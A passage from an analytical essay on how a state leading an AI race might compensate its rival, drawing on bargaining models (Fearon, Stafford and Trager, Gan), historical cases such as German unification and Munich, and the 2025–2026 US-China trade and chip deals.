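The leader's legislature may be slow to approve such a concession. In 2010 the members of the International Monetary Fund agreed to raise China's share of the votes from about 4 to 6 per cent, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. A vote is also valuable only while the leader respects the institution. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation, even though France and Russia, which both hold vetoes, opposed the invasion. A leader with a decisive advantage in AI could likewise act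 without an institution's approval, even if China kept all its votes there.

A larger offer would be a sphere of influence, a region in which the leader agreed not to compete with its rival. In October 1944 Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin divided influence in south-eastern Europe by percentages. Britain was to have 90 per cent in Greece, the Soviet Union 90 per cent in Romania, and each country half in Hungary and Yugoslavia. Stalin did not intervene when British troops fought Greek communists in Athens two months later. But the two foreign ministers soon reduced Britain's share in Hungary, and Britain did not get even that because the Red Army occupied the country.

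In both Greece and Hungary, the outcome depended on whose troops were there. China could expect to keep a sphere of influence in Asia for as long as its own forces and trade could hold it. Neighbouring countries would bear much of the harm from the deal, and they could resist it or arm themselves.

### What Moscow received for East Germany

The Soviet Union accepted a much larger loss in 1990, when East and West Germany united and the united Germany stayed in NATO. Moscow had about 340,000 troops in East Germany and, as one of the four main victors of the Second World War, still had legal rights over Germany as a whole. It could have delayed unification or made it dangerous, but its economy was failing and it badly needed loans.

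West Germany had already guaranteed a bank loan of 5 billion marks that summer. In early September, Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered Mikhail Gorbachev 8 billion marks towards moving the troops home. Gorbachev said this would lead to a dead end. Three days later they settled on 12 billion marks and an interest-free loan of 3 billion, together worth roughly 9.5 billion dollars at the time. More than half of the 12 billion was for housing the returning soldiers in the Soviet Union.

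The treaty that the two German states and the four powers signed in Moscow on September 12, 1990 put several assurances in writing:

- Germany would accept its existing borders, including the one with Poland.
- It would have no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and no more than 370,000 troops.
- Soviet troops would leave by the end of 1994. After that, no foreign troops or nuclear weapons would be stationed in the former East Germany.

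These terms have largely held. Germany kept paying after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and in 1992 it promised Russia another 550 million marks in return for an earlier withdrawal. The last Russian troops left in August 1994. Until then Germany had good reason to pay, because thousands of foreign soldiers would have stayed on its soil if it had stopped.

The dispute is over NATO's expansion east of Germany. In February 1990 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" eastward if a united Germany stayed in the alliance. The treaty limits what NATO can do in eastern Germany but does not cover other countries. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and eleven more countries in central and eastern Europe had joined by 2020.

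Historians and political scientists disagree about whether NATO's eastward enlargement broke a promise. Mark Kramer argued in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009) that the 1990 talks concerned only Germany, and that nobody discussed Poland or Hungary. Joshua Shifrinson replied in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016) that American officials repeatedly gave Moscow the impression that NATO would not expand, and that informal assurances often matter in diplomacy. Gorbachev later said that the parties had not discussed wider enlargement in 1990, but that enlargement violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

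Kramer makes the better case about what the parties agreed, since a government that wanted a lasting limit on NATO could have asked for it in the treaty. Shifrinson's evidence is still a warning to anyone designing an AI deal that two sides can remember the same conversation differently for decades. Putin used the resulting grievance to justify his demands on NATO before he invaded Ukraine in 2022.

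German unification is encouraging evidence for side payments because it shows that a great power will sometimes give up a major strategic position in exchange for money and written assurances. But Moscow kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so accepting the deal did not make its survival depend on NATO's restraint. If China expected AI to undo its nuclear deterrent, it would be in a much weaker position than Gorbachev was.

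### Territory that changes the balance of power

Territory is a more secure side payment than a promise, because the leader can take it back only by force. But land can also strengthen its new owner, and Fearon's 1996 model of repeated demands for land shows when this leads to war.

Let *x* be the share of the land that the demanding state holds and *p*(*x*) its chance of winning a war, which rises with *x*. The threatened state discounts the future by *δ* and would lose *c* by fighting. It accepts a new division *x*′ if

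[1 − *p*(*x*)]/(1 − *δ*) − *c* ≤ (1 − *x*′) + *δ*{[1 − *p*(*x*′)]/(1 − *δ*) − *c*}

The left side is what the state facing the demand can expect from fighting now, at the present odds. The right side is one period's income from the land it keeps, plus the value of being able to fight in the next period, at worse odds. The demanding state asks for exactly enough land to make the two sides equal.

How far the demands go depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning a war. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a war would reduce the threatened state's payoff by 0.5, and the two states start with half the land each and even odds of winning.

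| Change in the odds for each percentage point of land | What happens |
|---|---|
| Half a point | The demanding state's share rises towards 60 per cent and settles there |
| One point | It gains half a percentage point per period and has everything after about 100 periods |
| Two points | Its gains get larger each time, and it has everything after 36 periods |

When land has little effect on the odds of winning a war, the threatened state becomes more willing to fight as it loses territory, because each further loss hurts it more than it reduces its chance of winning. When land has a large effect, a small advantage grows into a complete one. In the last row, a demanding state that started with 40 per cent of the land instead of 50 would have had to keep making concessions until it had almost nothing.

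None of these cases involves a war, but war can come if the odds of winning one jump, for example because the land is a mountain pass or a line of forts. Suppose the land is worth 10 in total and each state holds half, but the demanding state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. If it would also lose 0.5 by fighting, war is worth 5.5 to it and keeping half the land is worth only 5, so it wants more. Giving it 60 per cent of the land for good would be worth 6 to it and 4 to the other state, which is better for both than fighting.

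Now suppose that any land beyond the halfway line would raise the demanding state's chance of winning to 90 per cent. The threatened state can expect 3.5 if it fights now, but only about 0.95 if it gives up even a little land, so it fights. The demanding state would like to promise to stop at 60 per cent, but neither side believes that it would.

Powell uses the Munich crisis of 1938 as an example of bargaining over something that affects future power. Czechoslovakia had built its main defences against Germany in the borderlands that Hitler demanded. Once it had given up the borderlands, it had little chance of defending the rest of the country, and German troops entered Prague less than six months later.

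In the model, if states can transfer land only in large pieces and both sides are patient, the threatened state refuses to make even the smallest possible concession because it would lose too much. War follows if the other side would rather fight than accept the existing division. If neither side would rather fight, the division stays as it is.

### Taiwan as a possible concession

The obvious territorial concession in a deal with China would concern Taiwan, which Beijing claims but has never governed since the People's Republic was founded in 1949. The governments involved hold different positions:

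- Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. It says it prefers peaceful unification but has not ruled out force.
- Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency. Its present government says that Beijing has no right to represent the island and that only Taiwan's people can decide its future. In surveys, most of them favour some version of the status quo.
- Washington acknowledges Beijing's claim without endorsing it, sells Taiwan weapons and opposes any change to the status quo by force. It has traditionally left open whether it would defend the island.

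The United States can't hand over Taiwan, so it could only offer to change its own behaviour. It could sell fewer weapons to Taiwan, declare that it opposes independence, or say that it would not fight for the island. In *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (2015), Charles Glaser proposed that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan in return for China peacefully settling its disputes in the South and East China Seas and accepting America's long-term military role in East Asia. He thought this would remove the most likely cause of war between the two countries.

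Nancy Bernkopf Tucker and Bonnie Glaser argued against abandoning Taiwan in *Should the United States Abandon Taiwan?* (2011). They expected it to damage other allies' trust and encourage Beijing to ask for more. Another objection is that Washington would be bargaining with the future of 23 million people without their consent.

Under Fearon's model, the answer depends mainly on whether control of Taiwan would increase China's power gradually or suddenly. The island lies between China's coast and the open Pacific, so Chinese submarines and aircraft based there could reach the ocean more easily. Its chip factories also supply the leading American AI developers. A concession over Taiwan meant to compensate China for losing the AI race could therefore help China win it.

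The factories might be less useful to China than they seem. They depend on Dutch lithography machines, American software and Japanese chemicals. Foreign suppliers could stop servicing them, and a war could wreck them. But even if China could not run them, their loss would hurt the United States, and the gap between the two countries could narrow quickly. Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, is building plants in Arizona, which will make the island less decisive for AI over time. Some Taiwanese worry that this will give Americans less reason to defend the island.

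Sovereignty over Taiwan is a good example of a concession that can't be made in small steps. On Fearon's account, that could help explain why Taiwan's status has changed so little since 1949. Beijing is dissatisfied but has so far considered war not worth the losses, while Taipei and Washington see no small transfer of sovereignty that would satisfy Beijing. Washington could make smaller concessions without suddenly increasing Chinese power, but a later president could reverse most of them within weeks.

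### What the rival would still hold

If the rival stops racing and the leader pulls far ahead, how much of the payment the rival keeps depends on what the leader would have to do to take it back.

| Payment | How the leader could take it back | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A promise not to attack | By breaking its word | The rival's own weapons |
| Recognition | By making a statement | The leader has little to gain |
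| Votes in an institution | By ignoring the institution | The leader's need for other members' cooperation |
| A sphere of influence | By backing the rival's opponents there | The rival's troops and trade in the region |
| Withdrawal of the leader's forces | By sending them back | The time it takes, and the consent of the host country |
| Land that the rival governs | By invading and occupying it | The rival's army, the population and the risk of nuclear war |

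Land that the rival governs is the safest of these concessions for the rival, because the leader would have to fight a war to recover it, while it can cancel most of the others by changing its policy. A withdrawal of forces is the next safest, since the leader needs time and a willing host to bring them back, and the rival would see them coming. A promise not to attack is the least safe, because the leader would break it in the very situation the rival fears.

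A leader with a decisive advantage could take back any of these concessions, including land. But Fearon's model suggests that it would not always do so, because some holdings are worth less to the stronger state than what it would lose by seizing them. By that reasoning, China could be more confident of keeping a few disputed reefs in the South China Sea than of keeping Taiwan.

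## Linking AI to other disputes

A concession, such as a few disputed reefs, works well as a side payment when the rival values it much more than the leader does. Issue linkage relies on these differences, which can make a deal possible where there was none.

Suppose the leader and the rival both want the AI lead and also disagree about a second issue, such as control of a stretch of sea. They cannot split either issue, and they value the two issues differently.

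| | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| AI lead | 100 | 60 |
| Second issue | 30 | 70 |
| Both together | 130 | 130 |

Each side has an even chance of winning a fight and loses 10 by fighting. If the two sides bargain over the AI lead alone, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to the leader and 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20 to the rival, so neither will concede the lead for nothing. If they bargain over the second issue alone, fighting is worth 5 to the leader and 25 to the rival, so neither will concede that for nothing either.

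If they swap, the leader takes the AI lead and gets 100, and the rival takes the second issue and gets 70. A single fight over both issues would be worth 0.5 × 130 − 10 = 55 to each, so both sides prefer the swap, even though no money changes hands. Together they gain 60, of which 20 comes from avoiding the fight and 40 from giving each issue to the side that values it more.

The swap would fail if the rival cared much more about the AI lead. At even odds and a cost of 10, the rival accepts only if it values the second issue at more than the value it places on the AI lead minus 20. A rival that feared for its independence might value the AI lead at 200, and would then accept only if it valued the second issue at more than 180. Few disputes between states matter that much, so the leader would probably have to concede several at once.

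### The swap after the leader pulls ahead

As long as the odds are even, linkage helps to protect the swap. The leader could expect to gain 5 by fighting for the second issue alone, but the rival could respond by reopening the contest for the AI lead. A fight over both issues is worth only 55 to the leader, compared with the 100 it already has.

Now suppose the AI lead raises the leader's chance of winning a fight to 95 per cent. Seizing the second issue is then worth 0.95 × 30 − 10 = 18.5 to the leader. The rival can no longer deter this by reopening the contest, because a fight over everything would be worth 113.5 to the leader and −3.5 to the rival. The rival might give up the second issue without a fight, in which case the leader would gain the full 30. A rival that foresees this will put no value on the swap and will fight now.

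The leader could gain 18.5 by cheating if the rival resists and 30 if it does not, so the swap needs a safeguard that would make the leader lose more than that if it cheated. Choosing the right issue can make this much easier, because at these odds and losses from fighting, the leader gains from using force only if it values the second issue at more than about 10.5. A rival should therefore ask for things it wants badly and the leader hardly wants. This would not be enough if AI reduced the leader's losses from fighting to almost nothing.

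### Why an offer to link can fail

James Morrow argued in *Signaling Difficulties with Linkage in Crisis Bargaining* (1992) that a state's offer to link issues may signal weakness as well as a willingness to compromise, and that this can prevent a compromise.

In the example, suppose the rival does not know whether a fight would cost the leader 10 or 50. To avoid a fight, the leader would add up to 45 in money to the swap if the cost were 10, and up to 85 if it were 50. A rival that takes the offer as a sign of weakness might demand 60. A leader whose cost is 10 would refuse, and the two would go to war even though the original swap suited both.

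Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, is more hopeful about bargaining over several issues. In his model, one state threatens another, and neither knows how much the other cares about each issue. When they dispute only one issue, a threat that a state loses nothing by making is uninformative, because a bluffing state would make it too. With two issues, a state can give way on one to make its threat over the other more believable.

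In Trager's example, peace is worth 50 to the threatening state if it gets its way on both issues, and war is worth 20. Losing an issue it cares about lowers the value of peace by 35, and losing one it does not care about lowers it by 5. Any given issue has a 60 per cent chance of mattering to either side. If the threatening state cares only about the first issue and admits it, the other side is certain to concede that issue, which is worth 45. If the threatening state claims to care about both, the other side concedes both 64 per cent of the time and refuses to concede either 36 per cent of the time, which leads to war. Exaggerating is worth only 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2, so the state does better to be honest.

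Trager opens with President Kennedy's 1961 meeting with Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna. Kennedy wanted to convince Khrushchev that the United States would not give way over Berlin, and told him that they were not talking about Laos. Similarly, if a leader in AI made real concessions on trade but none on its best chips, its refusal on chips would be easier to believe.

Such signals work best when the other side is likely to resist. In one version of the model, the chance of conflict falls from 73 to 43 per cent as the threatened state becomes less willing to fight for one of the issues. Beyond a certain point, the threatening state is so tempted to ask for more that its statements become less informative, and the chance of conflict jumps from below 40 per cent to above 60. If falling behind in AI made a rival more likely to yield, the rival might find it harder to tell which of the leader's demands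 were serious.

Morrow's problem can still arise in Trager's model. If each state expects the other to treat an offer of compromise as weakness, neither makes one, so neither learns that its expectation was wrong. Two governments that regularly trade concessions on smaller matters are less likely to get stuck this way, which is a reason to practise linkage before the stakes are high.

Linkage also allows a quarrel over one issue to bring down agreements on others. Suppose each of two agreements has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in a given year. If they are separate, each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year. If the failure of either ends both, the chance falls to 81 per cent, and with five linked agreements it falls to 59 per cent. The prospect of losing everything discourages cheating, so linkage can still be worthwhile. But that deterrent would have to roughly halve each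 agreement's risk of breaking down to justify linking two, and cut it by about four fifths to justify linking five.

Such a link damaged American relations with Japan half a century ago. In November 1969 President Nixon agreed to return Okinawa, which the United States had governed since 1945, and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately promised to limit Japan's textile exports. But Sato could not get the Japanese textile industry to agree. The dispute lasted until October 1971, when Japan accepted limits only because Nixon threatened to impose quotas. Okinawa returned to Japan the following May.

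### Evidence from alliances

The best statistical evidence on linkage comes from attempts to form alliances. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, combining a database of signed treaties with new data on failed negotiations. He included the failures because successful negotiations alone could not show what made them succeed. Among otherwise similar negotiations, an offer of trade terms raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points.

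States also have to keep linked agreements. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast, 2013) studies this using buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. Buffer states are a hard test because other countries often invade them and their allies are tempted to desert them. The results suggest that trade terms make alliances more credible even for these states.

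An increase of 36 points is large, but some of it may not be due to the offers. Matching can remove only the differences researchers have measured, and governments may offer trade terms when they already expect to agree. States discussing an alliance also usually share an enemy. The United States and China would be bargaining against each other, so linkage may help them less.

*Linkage Diplomacy* (Davis 2008) examined one case, the alliance between Britain and Japan from 1902 to 1923. In 1911 Japan lowered tariffs on some British goods, although Britain had very few tariffs to cut in return. They renewed the alliance that summer. Japan could accept lopsided trade terms because it also wanted Britain's military backing, and Britain could decline to renew the alliance if Japan disappointed it. A leader with a decisive advantage in AI would not need its rival's goodwill in this way, and the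 rival would have nothing comparable to withhold.

### Chips, rare earths and tariffs

The United States and China have been linking disputes since the spring of 2025, when US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on US goods reached 125 per cent. China also began requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, hard drives and weapons. The two governments have since made a series of short-term deals.

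| Deal | What the United States gave | What China gave | How long the terms were to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Removed most of the tariffs it had added in April and suspended 24 points of another | Did much the same, and agreed to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures | 90 days, later extended to November 10, 2025 |
| November 2025 | Cut its tariffs by 10 points, and suspended new export controls and shipping measures | Suspended new controls on rare earths, licensed exports of five groups of minerals, and promised to buy soybeans | Mostly one year |
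| September 2026 | Kept its measures suspended | Kept its measures suspended | Two months, to January 10, 2027 |

*President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (White House, 2025) gives the American account of the May deal. China cut its own tariffs and agreed to suspend or remove the other measures it had taken against the United States since April 2. Washington understood these to include the limits on rare earth exports, and complained when shipments were slow to resume. The two sides soon added chips to the bargaining. In April the United States had restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In July it agreed to allow them again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described this as part of a deal over rare earth magnets.

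The truce nearly collapsed that autumn because of export controls. On September 29 the United States extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths, including case-by-case reviews of exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Both sides suspended their new controls within a few weeks.

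The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised in November. China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It would also drop its investigations of American chip companies, stop shipping certain chemicals used to make fentanyl, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years. The United States would suspend its ownership rule for a year, along with measures against Chinese shipping.

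Both sides have kept most of these terms. In September 2026 US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said China was meeting its soybean target but falling short on a promise to buy other farm products (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). He extended the truce anyway. On November 9 China renewed its suspension of tariffs, port fees and controls on 16 American entities, and Washington did the same for its shipping measures and ownership rule (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs*, 2026). China also extended its pause on rare earth curbs by two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026).

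These deals have lasted partly because neither side has had to trust the other for long. Within days, China can stop issuing licences and the United States can restore its tariffs. Neither concession changes the balance of power so quickly that the other side cannot respond. A promise to accept second place in AI would have neither advantage. But short terms also give each government a new chance to threaten the other whenever a deadline approaches.

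Access to American chips has been a weaker form of payment than expected. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. In November 2026 it was still the best chip that China could buy under licence, but Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own chip industry. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right about the orders, Beijing would rather avoid depending on American chips than have more computing power now, and it will not concede much in return for permission to buy them.

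### The American chip rule of November 2026

A week after both sides renewed the truce, Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips. The rule closes a gap in earlier controls, which stopped Chinese companies from importing the best American chips but not from renting them in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed that amount have 90 days to get a licence.

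The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear buyers there will pass the chips on to China. The US export control agency, BIS (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Treasury has also been negotiating the trade truce with China.

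China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rule, which it said departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry made the same complaint, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But the American commitments the White House published in November 2025 do not include a promise to avoid new chip controls. As with NATO's expansion, one side believes the other has broken an understanding that is not in the published terms.

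The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and China had not retaliated by then. The 90 days for existing data centres run until mid-February, about five weeks after the truce expires, so either government could still bring the rule into the next round of trade talks.

None of these deals has settled who leads in AI. The United States and China have exchanged concessions on inputs to AI, such as chips and minerals, and on tariffs and soybeans. China has not agreed to slow its AI development or to accept an American lead, and the United States has not offered to pay it for either. The sums are small compared with what AI supremacy could be worth. The tariff cuts now under discussion cover about 30 billion dollars of each country's imports from the other, mostly farm products and consumer goods.

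### Talks about AI itself

The American and Chinese governments began discussing AI directly within their trade talks. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of the eighth round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments said they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, in announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American announcement uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

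Describing the agenda on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep humans in control, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures would help both countries whichever is ahead, so the two governments can agree on them without a side payment. Limits on development would be harder to agree on. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

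AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had agreed on the narrower principle that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers far more, but other countries could hardly check whether an officer had considered a decision or just approved what a machine recommended.

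Holding AI talks alongside trade talks makes it easier to exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other. It also exposes the AI talks to disputes over trade and technology, and there have been several. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry objected strongly, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The AI talks have continued despite this dispute and the chip rule.

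Some officials may want to add larger issues. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank, notes that Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip". So far, though, progress has been easiest on farm goods. George Chen, a consultant interviewed in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks the two sides may prefer to start with farm goods and build trust before they turn to AI and chips.

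Bessent has kept competition out of the bargain, saying that the race for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on military decisions. He also said that American companies needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will have to decide what happens to the tariff truce.

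## Sharing technology so that the rival keeps its leverage

Washington and Beijing can restore their tariffs within days if the truce fails, but a rival that gave up advanced AI for money would soon have no comparable way to respond if the payments stopped. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that the leader share knowledge instead of paying money. The rival stops trying to build the most powerful AI, and the leader keeps sharing its older discoveries, so the rival never falls further behind than it was at the start. If the leader stops sharing, the rival can resume racing.

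The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to make weapons.

### How the exchange works

In the model, two states accumulate knowledge of AI, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
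2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It also has a fixed chance of causing a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. A discovery may take a state past the threshold for "transformative AI". Nobody knows where the threshold is, so each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of crossing it. The first state across wins, and the game ends.
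4. If nobody has won, the state with more knowledge decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Every discovery brings a steady income. If only one state has the discovery, it keeps all the income, and if two states have it, they split the income equally. In every period after the race, the winner also gains something and the loser loses something.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the rival one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the rival does any research, the deal ends and both states race from then on. (Game theorists call such a permanent punishment a grim trigger.)

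The leader gains because it is now certain to win. The rival gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one state experiments and the rival receives only technology the leader has already tested.

### How far behind the rival must be

Stafford and Trager work through a case with a discount factor of 0.95. Research produces a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, so a leader working alone needs 25 periods on average. A discovery brings in 0.9 per period, and each state that does research causes expected harm of 0.25 per period to both. Winning is worth 1 in every later period, and losing is worth −4.

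A leader that shares a discovery gives up half the income from it, or 0.45 in every later period, which is worth about 8.6 today. If it refuses to share, it keeps that income but starts a race it might lose.

The table shows what each choice is worth, starting from the knowledge each state already has. The leader chooses just after a discovery.

| Gap in discoveries | Rival's chance of winning a race | Rival: keep the deal or race | Leader: share or withhold | Result |
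|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 or 1.7 | 26.8 or 23.7 | The rival races |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 or −4.7 | 26.8 or 26.0 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 or −8.2 | 26.8 or 27.3 | The leader stops sharing |

When the rival is only one discovery behind, its chance of winning is too high for it to accept a deal. When it is three or more behind, the leader would rather risk a race than accept the drawbacks of sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. With other numbers, a deal may be possible at more than one size of gap.

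Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. If losing the race lowered the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the rival would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never share, because it would not fear defeat enough.

With the other numbers unchanged, a large enough gap prevents a race if an ordinary discovery brings in less than 0.5 per period. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. Below about 0.33, a rival that is very far behind stops research of its own accord. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the rival would keep going, but the leader would share its technology, however large the gap, to avoid the failures. Above 0.5, the leader shares only if it is afraid of losing.

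The Goldilocks case looks closer to the present contest. AI is already so useful in business and war that China would probably keep developing it even if it had no hope of overtaking the United States. But nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries fit into a lead of four to eight months, so we cannot use the model to judge whether today's gap is the right size. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also emphasizes the gap, because a state that is ahead has room to pause, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners.

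### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays in money. The rival stops its research as before, but the leader keeps every discovery to itself, so the gap grows. In the example, a rival that starts two discoveries behind has a 24 per cent chance of winning a race. After the leader made ten more discoveries, the rival's chance would be below 1 per cent, and the leader would have little reason to keep paying it to hold back.

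If the gap will eventually become so large that the rival would not race even without payment, the leader will stop paying at that point. The rival expects this, so it would start racing shortly before. The leader expects that too and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the two never make the deal. Powell's commitment problem takes the same form, since the leader's growing strength removes its reason to pay.

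A lump sum avoids the missed payments, but the rival could take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge over time works better because the leader has to keep sharing or the rival could return to the race, and the rival has to stay out if it wants the next discovery.

Cash is sometimes the better choice, and for some values in the model it is the only payment that works. If discoveries come slowly, the rival can expect many payments before the leader stops paying, even when transformative AI is only one discovery away. Sharing knowledge works better when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still many discoveries away. AI is certainly advancing quickly now, but it is much less clear whether transformative AI is far off. If it is near, the rival would receive only a few discoveries before losing the race for good.

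Neither state needs to see everything the other does for the deal to work. In one extension of the model, the rival can do research in secret while it collects the leader's discoveries. It can't use its own findings openly, and a failure would expose it. If the threshold is far away or failures do enough damage, the rival is better off not cheating. In another extension, the rival cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This deal can also work, but it may collapse by accident, because an unlucky leader with nothing to share looks the same as a cheating one.

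Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Either would give the rival knowledge, but to race, a state also needs chips, electricity and experienced researchers. In the model, a rival that has done no research for 20 periods is still as good at research as before. But if its chance of making a discovery had fallen from 40 to 20 per cent over that time, its chance of winning from two discoveries behind would fall from 24 to about 1 per cent, and the leader could stop sharing with little to fear.

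To keep its leverage, a rival should insist on continuing its own research. Stafford and Trager suggest that the deal could permit research in related areas that did not bring the rival too close to transformative AI. The rival should also want access to chips, which the United States now restricts.

### What happens after the threshold

Once one state crosses the threshold, the model ends and neither state can act again. From then on the loser suffers a fixed loss, which the deal does not reduce. A rival two discoveries behind would lose a race about 76 per cent of the time, and accepting the deal makes its defeat certain. It accepts because the knowledge it receives along the way, and the research costs and failures it avoids, are worth slightly more to it than its chance of winning.

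That balance changes if the rival expects worse treatment. If it would lose 6 per period after defeat instead of 4, it would refuse the deal when it was two discoveries behind and accept only when it was three behind, where its chance of winning is lower. So the more a state fears the winner, the weaker it must be before it will stand aside. If defeat meant the end of its independence, it might refuse until it had almost no chance of winning.

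A rival's ability to return to the race also loses its value once the race is over. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which the victim of a first strike may still be able to retaliate. If a first strike has an even chance of disarming the victim, the prize must be worth at least as much to the attacker as avoiding the harm from retaliation. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must be worth at least nine times as much. But in that model, a state that lost the race to a leader with full control of its AI would have no comparable way to strike back.

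This conclusion assumes that AI overcomes nuclear deterrence, which Fearon doubts. If he is right, the rival would keep some leverage after the threshold, but from its nuclear weapons rather than from the shared technology.

### Growing in step

The rival's leverage can last longer if neither side is allowed to get too far ahead. Forethought suggests that two powers could agree to grow in proportion, roughly keeping their initial balance. If one grew too fast or tried to take more than its share, the other would retaliate on a similar scale.

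Suppose each side gains 1 more per period from cooperating than from an open contest, and both have a discount factor of 0.95. If cooperation ended for good, each would lose future gains worth 19 today, so neither will cheat for a smaller gain. According to Forethought, this arrangement requires that each side can see the other's resources and capabilities, that both care enough about the future, and that no single act of cheating can be decisive. A state that could gain a decisive advantage in one step would have no reason to fear retaliation, and Forethought worries that it might build up the necessary technology in secret.

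In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) shows that a constant gap may not be enough even if both sides can measure it. In his model, two countries stop improving their AI while one is six months behind. If the country behind began cheating at once, it would take 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress had come from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. But both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so a secret project would catch up in 8.6 months if it began after one year, and in 5.7 months if it began after two.

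The leader has to discover the project within that time. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0, so a roughly one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the leader has *w* months to respond, inspectors must detect cheating at a rate of at least 0.383/*w* per month. Each country gains enough from the pause to pay for a rate of at most 0.0556 per month. The pause therefore works only while *w* is at least 6.9 months, and *w* falls below that after about 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months.

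If a country six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in only 4.4 months, and no pause could begin at the original cost of inspections. Gan's figures are illustrative, but they point to a problem for any deal based on a fixed gap. Giving the rival more chips strengthens its threat to resume the race, but also leaves the leader less time to respond if the rival cheats.

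Forethought also considers renegotiating the deal in stages. A first agreement might cover only the resources that states could use within about 20 years, and commit them to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent would be. An expiry date limits how much either side can lose from a bad bargain. But if one side has become much stronger by then, it can demand far better terms, and both sides have a reason to race for a strong position before the talks. The deal might then collapse well before it expires.

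### Leaving AI projects open to sabotage

Even a rival that cannot win the race has leverage if it can stop the leader from winning. This is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to produce.

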